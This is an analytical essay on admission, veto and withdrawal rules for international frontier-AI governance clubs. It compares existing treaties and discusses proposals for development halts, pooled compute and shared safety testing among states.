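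They consider a new informal group of the most advanced AI nations, and recommend something similar as the core of a two-track summit. Criteria for the core could include a state's AI capabilities, the developers under its jurisdiction, its concentration of experts and its regulation. On that basis they suggest sixteen possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leading AI companies could attend as observers. More countries would join a second track on the public benefits of AI, either invited by the host or proposed by a committee of core members.

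Who would admit a seventeenth member depends on which of its options the group adopts. If the core states decide, membership is exclusive, and the vote they choose determines whether admission requires a majority or unanimity. If the host decides, none of the rules in the theory fits, because one member admits a newcomer on behalf of all the others. As under open membership, the other members have no vote even if they would lose from the newcomer's presence, but the newcomer still needs the host's approval.

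### The rules side by side

| Arrangement | Who may apply | Who decides | What outsiders go without | If a member leaves | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Any party to the Vienna Convention | The applicant | Trade in the chemicals, unless they comply anyway | One year's notice; others continue | Open membership, after a participation threshold |
| Paris Agreement | Any party to the UN climate convention | The applicant | A vote; use of its carbon market | One year's notice; others continue | Open membership, after a participation threshold |
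| NATO | European states | All members | The mutual defence guarantee | One year's notice; others continue | Unanimous accession |
| European Union | European states that respect its values | All member states and the European Parliament | Full rights in the single market; a vote | Usually two years at most; others continue | Unanimous accession |
| WTO | States and customs territories | Two thirds of members; consensus in practice | Guaranteed trade terms; dispute settlement | Six months' notice; others continue | Between majority and unanimous accession |
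| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Governments able to supply listed goods | All members | A say in the export guidelines | Informal; others continue | Unanimous accession |
| Antarctic Treaty | Any UN member | The applicant; for voting rights, all consultative parties | A vote, which many parties also lack | Exit only in connection with amendments; others continue | Open outer tier, unanimous accession to the inner one |
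| Test-Ban Treaty | Any state | The applicant, but 44 named states must ratify first | Nothing until it takes effect | Six months' notice once in force; others continue | Unanimous formation among the 44, open membership for the rest |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Other states, once it is in force | All parties, with the Council's ministers | A vote among the parties | About three months' notice; others continue | Unanimous accession |
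| Network of AI institutes | Governments with shared values | Existing members, informally | Joint work on testing | Informal; others continue | Exclusive membership |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Supporters, for the Friends Group only | The G7 for its own membership | A part in writing the principles | Informal; others continue | Exclusive core, nearly open outer tier |
| Pax Silica | States that receive an invitation | The United States in the lead | Joint supply-chain projects | Non-binding; others continue | Exclusive membership, without an exact match |
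| WAICO | Any state, as China describes it | The applicant, so far | Planned help with AI capacity | No exit yet | Open membership, provisionally |
| US–China dialogue | No third state | Both governments | A seat | The dialogue ends | Unanimous formation with two players |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | All states; council seats by agreement | The council, by consensus, for its own seats | Unsupervised and supervised use of large chip clusters | The leaver faces the measures against outsiders | Two tiers; unanimous accession to the council |
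| Belfield's partnership | US allies and companies | The United States and its partners | The project's chips and models | The leaver gives up chip access | Exclusive membership |
| Velasco and colleagues' group | States that meet capability criteria | Core members or the host | A part in decisions on advanced AI | Informal; others continue | Exclusive membership if members decide, none if the host does |

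Apart from the US–China dialogue, none of the existing arrangements ends when one member leaves. Even the Test-Ban Treaty, which any of 44 states can prevent from entering into force, would survive the exit of any of them once in force. The full unanimity rule of the Gamma game, under which one member's exit dissolves the coalition, is common only between two parties. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew.

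The coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues could behave in the same way, even though it is meant to have many members. They consider the plan unworkable unless both the United States and China take part. If either left, the council would have only one member and the inspections only one guarantor. If a smaller state withdrew, the coalition would carry on without it and subject it to export controls.

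## Whether the case for exclusive entry carries over to frontier AI

The case for exclusive entry comes mainly from models of unequal states that supply a public good. Economists don't seem to have compared entry rules in a formal model of AI agreements among several states. The nearest thing is a two-player model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which asks whether rivals would sign a treaty at all. Applying the treaty results to AI is therefore an argument by analogy, and it needs five premises:

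1. The club's work benefits outsiders.
2. Some state whose entry would weaken the club wants to join.
3. Members would really refuse that state.
4. Refusal doesn't cost more cooperation than it saves.
5. Members comply with the agreement.

All five conditions hold in the earlier example of countries A, B and C, where a pact of two survives by refusing the third. If a club harms outsiders instead, a veto may keep it too small. The veto has no effect if no unwelcome state applies, or if members would admit it anyway. If members cheat, choosing them well achieves little.

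### Objections and replies

Much AI safety work looks like a public good. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) points out that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. But governments also form AI clubs for strategic advantage. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The next day, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

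Supporters can reply that keeping powerful systems away from careless or hostile users makes everyone safer, including people in China. Even if so, one outsider may gain in safety while another loses more in trade and military strength. A club with such mixed effects fits neither of the two classes that economists have studied.

The treaty models also cover eager applicants whose entry would leave the members worse off. With frontier AI, the more pressing problem is an essential state that doesn't want to join, and a right to refuse applicants doesn't solve it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

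The best defence of exclusive entry for frontier AI clubs is that an unwelcome applicant may be insincere. A state might join to read inspection reports or to vote against tighter limits. This is a good reason to control access to secrets and votes, but a weaker reason to stop a state from accepting limits and inspections.

Governments do refuse applicants, but often for reasons unrelated to the club's work. Turkey delayed Sweden's entry into NATO while seeking concessions, and a member of an AI club could do the same. Members might also admit a state that weakens the club if they need its chips or military bases. In the theory, refusal helps because members turn away the applicants that would do damage. If members choose on other grounds, a veto still keeps an applicant out, but there's no reason to expect a better club as a result.

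Whether refusing applicants does more good than harm depends on the alternatives. In the climate models, payments between members often achieved more than a vote on applicants, although the result depended on how members shared the gains. But such payments may be impossible in AI, because nobody can put a reliable price on a lead, and paying in chips or models could hand over the capability that worries the members.

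The hardest premise to defend is that members will comply. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models binding agreements, separating those that one member can end from those that need everyone's consent to end. It leaves out members who stay but break their promises. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that signatories can't shut down one another's AI development, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

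Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can track. Research on better algorithms is harder to see, and they rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Members could use an entry vote to admit only states they can inspect. But the states that matter most to a halt are rivals, which have the least reason to trust one another.

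### Three kinds of club

How well the premises hold depends on what the club does. The judgements in this table are inferences from the theory and the evidence on AI, since nobody has measured how well the premises hold.

| Premise | Limits on development | Pooled chips or models | Shared tests and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders benefit | Yes, from more safety and a chance to catch up | Rivals often lose | Mostly |
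| An unwelcome state wants to join | Sometimes, but reluctance matters more | Yes | Yes, including states that want the secrets |
| Members would refuse it | Doubtful if it is near the frontier | Yes, perhaps too readily | Yes |
| Refusal saves more than it costs | No, for states near the frontier | Doubtful | Yes for sensitive material, no for the rest |
| Members comply | Only with inspection | Contributions are easier to check than theft | Leaks are hard to trace |

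#### Limiting dangerous development

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures are rough and date from late 2025, but they suggest that a halt differs from the public-good models, in which every member's effort adds to a total. The value of a halt depends on who is still outside, because it lasts only until the most advanced outsider catches up.

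This makes refusing entry a poor tool for a limiting club. Turning away a state with few chips and researchers barely shortens the halt, but that state could seldom have done the club much harm if admitted. If members turn away a state near the frontier, the halt lasts only until that state catches up, however many others belong. Even a state with no AI industry can matter if foreign companies could move their data centres there.

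A halt in AI development makes outsiders safer while it lasts and also lets them catch up with the members. Both effects reward staying out, and members may leave the agreement when an outsider gets close. A state is less tempted to stay out or leave if it thinks continuing development would endanger itself. Participation therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous each government believes the technology is, and entry rules can't change that belief.

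So a limiting club should admit any state that accepts the limits and inspections. Members should be able to veto only who gets a seat on the decision-making council and who has access to secret inspection data. The two-tier agreement that Scher and colleagues propose comes close to this.

#### Pooling chips, models or capabilities

A pooling club resembles the association in Bloch's model, where three firms that shared technology shut out the fourth. States that pool chips to build a powerful model may also shut others out. If the project gives them a commercial or military advantage, each new member shares in that advantage and the remaining outsiders fall further behind.

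A veto can then keep the club smaller than would be best for the world, and possibly too small to succeed. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites expected capital spending of $700 billion or more by five American companies in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close to that. Ten states contributing $10 billion each a year would raise about a seventh of that amount.

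The two claims are compatible, because the companies' spending also pays for serving customers and for several competing projects. A single shared training programme would cost far less. But the partnership would find it hard to turn away a state with money, electricity or engineers.

The best argument against open entry is security. A new member could copy a model and leave, and the club could not recover it by a later vote. But keeping a hostile state out protects little if that state can steal the model anyway. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

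A pooling club could let only its members hold the model, while renting access to any state that met published conditions. This would reduce the harm to outsiders but leave them dependent on the members, who could cut off their access during a dispute.

Outsiders can also retaliate. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* notes that China could again use its control of rare earths to pressure Washington. Members that consider only the technology they keep from a rival will underestimate how much excluding that rival could hurt them.

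#### Sharing tests and warnings

The case for exclusive entry is strongest for a club that shares evaluation methods or information about threats. Members can keep this material from outsiders, who still benefit from the safer AI models that result. A new member may also leak what it learns, a risk that the classic models of coalition formation omit.

Suppose four institutes share a secret file on how to defeat the safeguards of current models. Each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it each year, so the chance of at least one leak is 7.8 per cent. A leak would cause every member a loss of 50. A fifth institute would bring information worth 2 to each member but has a 10 per cent chance of leaking the file. Its entry would raise the risk of a leak to 17 per cent and each existing member's expected loss by 4.6, so they refuse. They would admit an equally useful applicant that was as careful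 as they are, because its entry would raise each member's expected loss by only 0.9.

If the members had to admit everyone, the club would grow, but they would probably stop sharing the secret file and share only what they were willing to publish. Refusing applicants protects this sharing, an effect that does not appear in models where the members' effort is a public good.

The members could also admit the careless applicant but share only non-sensitive material with it. A joint call that France announced on 9 November 2026 takes a similar approach. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, and new supporters may still sign. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

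Warnings need different treatment from test methods, because a warning about a dangerous model may be most useful to the rival state that runs it. A club of allies could keep its test methods secret and still send warnings to everyone. In September, the United States and China discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. VOA reported in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

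### When only a few states are pivotal

Most early treaty models treat countries as identical. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* observes that in these models it hardly matters which countries join, only how many. In frontier AI, an agreement among twenty states may achieve less than one between two pivotal states. Which states are pivotal depends on the type of agreement. A limit on training needs the United States and China, but a limit on chip production also needs the Netherlands, where ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines.

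Club members cannot use a veto to bring in a pivotal state that prefers to stay out, but they might persuade it with a concession. In the two-player model, a state compares the value of an agreement with the value of winning the race, allowing for the chances of losing and of catastrophe. In that model, even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join. If it would not, the state that is behind could offer better terms.

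A simplified version shows how. Let an equal agreement be worth 1 to each state, winning be worth W, and losing or catastrophe be worth 0. If p is a state's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, and d is the chance of catastrophe, the state joins if

p(1 − d)W ≤ 1.

If p = 0.8 for the leader, p = 0.2 for the other state, d = 0.2 and W = 2, the leader expects 1.28 from racing and the other state expects 0.32. The leader therefore rejects an equal agreement, which would give it only 1. If the two can divide the agreement's total value of 2 freely, the other state could offer the leader 1.3 and keep 0.7, and both would do better than by racing. These numbers are invented, and real governments would disagree about every one of them. For example, a leader that thinks catastrophe unlikely would ask for more.

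Requiring every pivotal state to join removes the reward for staying out while others cooperate, as any minimum participation clause does, but it also lets each of those states demand payment for joining. In the four-player example, three of the players would each gain 4.5 by moving from no agreement to full cooperation, so together they could pay the fourth up to 13.5. If several players bargain this way, the agreement may never start.

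The threat to end an agreement if one member leaves is more believable when there are few members. The main objection to unanimous formation was that ninety-nine members wouldn't abandon their agreement because one had left. But if China left a halt, the United States would have little reason to continue alone for a gain of about six months. Ending the halt would be in America's own interest, so the threat wouldn't depend on any member's willingness to punish China. This inference from Scher and colleagues' figures applies only to pivotal states. If a state with no large data centres left, the others would have almost as much reason to continue as before.

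### The dispute over small and broad groups

People who favour small AI groups often appeal to speed. The Lowy Institute's *The minilateral moment is passing* attributes the effectiveness of small groups to a "logic of exclusion" and uses the G20 as a warning. The G20 began as a focused way to coordinate economic policy after the 2008 financial crisis, then added climate, health and AI until it had the same slow procedures it was supposed to avoid. Snower and Twomey (2026) make a more modest case in *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, recommending coalitions as second best because they consider global coordination infeasible and national regulation insufficient. They would use trade measures and sanctions to enforce the rules.

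In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) bases the case for exclusive entry on trust and mutual dependence among middle powers. In one of Liu's examples, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each specialise in part of the supply chain for chips that use light. If each part were irreplaceable, one company's exit would stop production without any treaty clause, much as one member's exit dissolves a coalition under unanimous formation. But such dependence can weaken. Liu notes that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea began to develop its own industry.

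Small groups can also control sensitive information more easily. Scher and colleagues list leaks through inspections as a drawback of their own proposal, though rivals would need those inspections to trust each other.

Ryan argues for broad membership in reply to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who proposed a coalition of democracies in June 2026. As Ryan describes it, this coalition would coordinate regulation, share chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation as a later aim. Ryan objects that inspectors need to see where the risks are, including in states outside the coalition, and that states will cooperate more readily with rules they helped write. He wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central part in setting standards.

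Ryan's argument about legitimacy is stronger than his argument about inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no inspection system, and Ryan recounts how negotiations for one collapsed in 2001. Even with broad membership, inspectors need governments to grant them access. Still, a group that excludes a rival has even less chance of inspecting it. Ryan's answer is to start designing inspections early.

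Supporters of broad membership also fear that closed groups will produce rival blocs. Guey and colleagues interpret China's WAICO as an institution built to contest the terms set by existing ones. They expected its members to overlap little with those of the Global Partnership on AI, a Western-led group that screens for shared values. But Arab 48 lists two of the partnership's members, Brazil and Serbia, among WAICO's founders, so countries can join both. The order of events also doesn't prove that Western exclusion caused WAICO, since China has long wanted to write its own AI rules. After the San Francisco Declaration, a Chinese spokesperson again objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

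Some evidence suggests that including rivals can bring results. Velasco and colleagues describe the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit as the first agreement to cover advanced AI companies from so many regions, including China. China had also attended the first summit. Because the commitments were voluntary, they show that rivals will sign the same text but not that they will accept burdensome limits.

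Inviting everyone wouldn't guarantee broad participation either. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that there are many frameworks for governing AI, but that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important ones. Small governments may lack the staff to attend.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of membership. Speed depends on how many states must approve a decision, secrecy on how many see the information, and coverage on how many accept the rules. One agreement can set a different number for each. The two sides still disagree about who should write the rules. The two-track summit that Velasco and colleagues recommend would leave decisions on the most advanced systems to its core states, while Ryan would give exposed countries a say in those decisions.

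### Designs between an open door and a veto

Published criteria can make exclusion less arbitrary. Velasco and colleagues think such criteria would give outsiders a clear path to membership, but expect governments to struggle to agree on fair ones. The criteria should match the harm the club wants to avoid. In the example of the leaked file, the members were concerned about the applicant's security, so a security audit would serve the same purpose as a veto. A test of national AI capability would not, because a capable state may still have poor security. An outside body should judge the result, or the members will keep their veto in practice.

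A small core with later accession lets willing states begin early. The San Francisco Declaration started with ten signatories, and the US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the same week. Founders may stop admitting states once growth no longer benefits them, as happened in the research club that stopped at four members. They can reduce this risk by writing the terms of accession into the founding text. Some states may also delay joining while others do the work. The core could offer early entrants cheaper access to computing or a seat on the council, though too generous a reward would recreate a closed inner circle.

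Transfers may appeal to states that fear losing access to AI. Chatham House reports that this fear has reduced middle powers' interest in strict governance. Belfield and Scher et al. both propose access to computing as an inducement. Rented computing in a monitored data centre is a safer inducement than chips or model files because the club can withdraw it if the recipient breaks the rules, which is also why recipients will prefer chips.

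An agreement could also name only the states whose absence would make it pointless, and require a minimum number of others without naming them. With the 95 per cent chance of acceptance assumed earlier, two named states would both ratify about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for all 44 states named in the Test-Ban Treaty. Finke warns that if an agreement can end only once a particular state has joined a global AI project, that state gains considerable influence over how long the agreement lasts. By the same reasoning, a state that must ratify before an agreement can start gains influence over when it starts. Governments can limit that influence by making only the most burdensome limits wait for the named states, while incident reports and shared tests begin at once.

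### What a departure should trigger

Finke imagines China and the members of NATO signing a limit on training, and recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limit. If the parties still couldn't agree, they could extend the arrangement for two years or end it. A member could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

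Finke bases the four months on the time a competitor would need to catch up. In this scenario, an outsider obtains enough chips for a large training run and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members would be free of the limit by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers analysed. If data centre construction gets faster, even four months may be too long.

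Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up. International law generally doesn't let a state leave a treaty without such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. But a state that can't leave lawfully may cheat instead, and Finke recognises that members will be more likely to violate an agreement that takes away too much of their sovereignty.

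The treaties in Finke's survey differ in what happens to the remaining members when one leaves. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the others carried on. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, notice from one party ended the treaty for all within two years. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Among the treaties with several members, this one came closest to the exit rule of unanimous formation. The rule didn't keep Japan in, because the threat of ending the treaty deters only a state that wants it to last.

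For frontier AI, the theory supports a response that depends on which state leaves. If a state with little capacity leaves, the rest should continue and apply to it whatever restrictions they apply to other outsiders. Ending the agreement whenever such a state left would give a minor member the power to destroy it. If a pivotal state gives notice, the others should meet immediately and decide before the notice expires whether the limits still make sense for them. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the move to the next phase if unanimity seems too unlikely. The same group could make this decision without the departing state.

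Such a review deters exit without automatically causing a break-up. By the same arithmetic as for delay, a player in the four-player example stays in the grand coalition if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the others would stop cooperating after it left. The chance may well be higher for a pivotal state in an AI agreement, since the others would have good reason to stop.

A fixed term weakens this deterrent as the end approaches, much as the last vote on membership did in Charness and Yang's experiment. Finke similarly worries that AI developers could prepare for the end of the limits if they were confident governments wouldn't renew them. The parties could reduce the problem by deciding on renewal well before the term ends, while each still has something to lose from a refusal.
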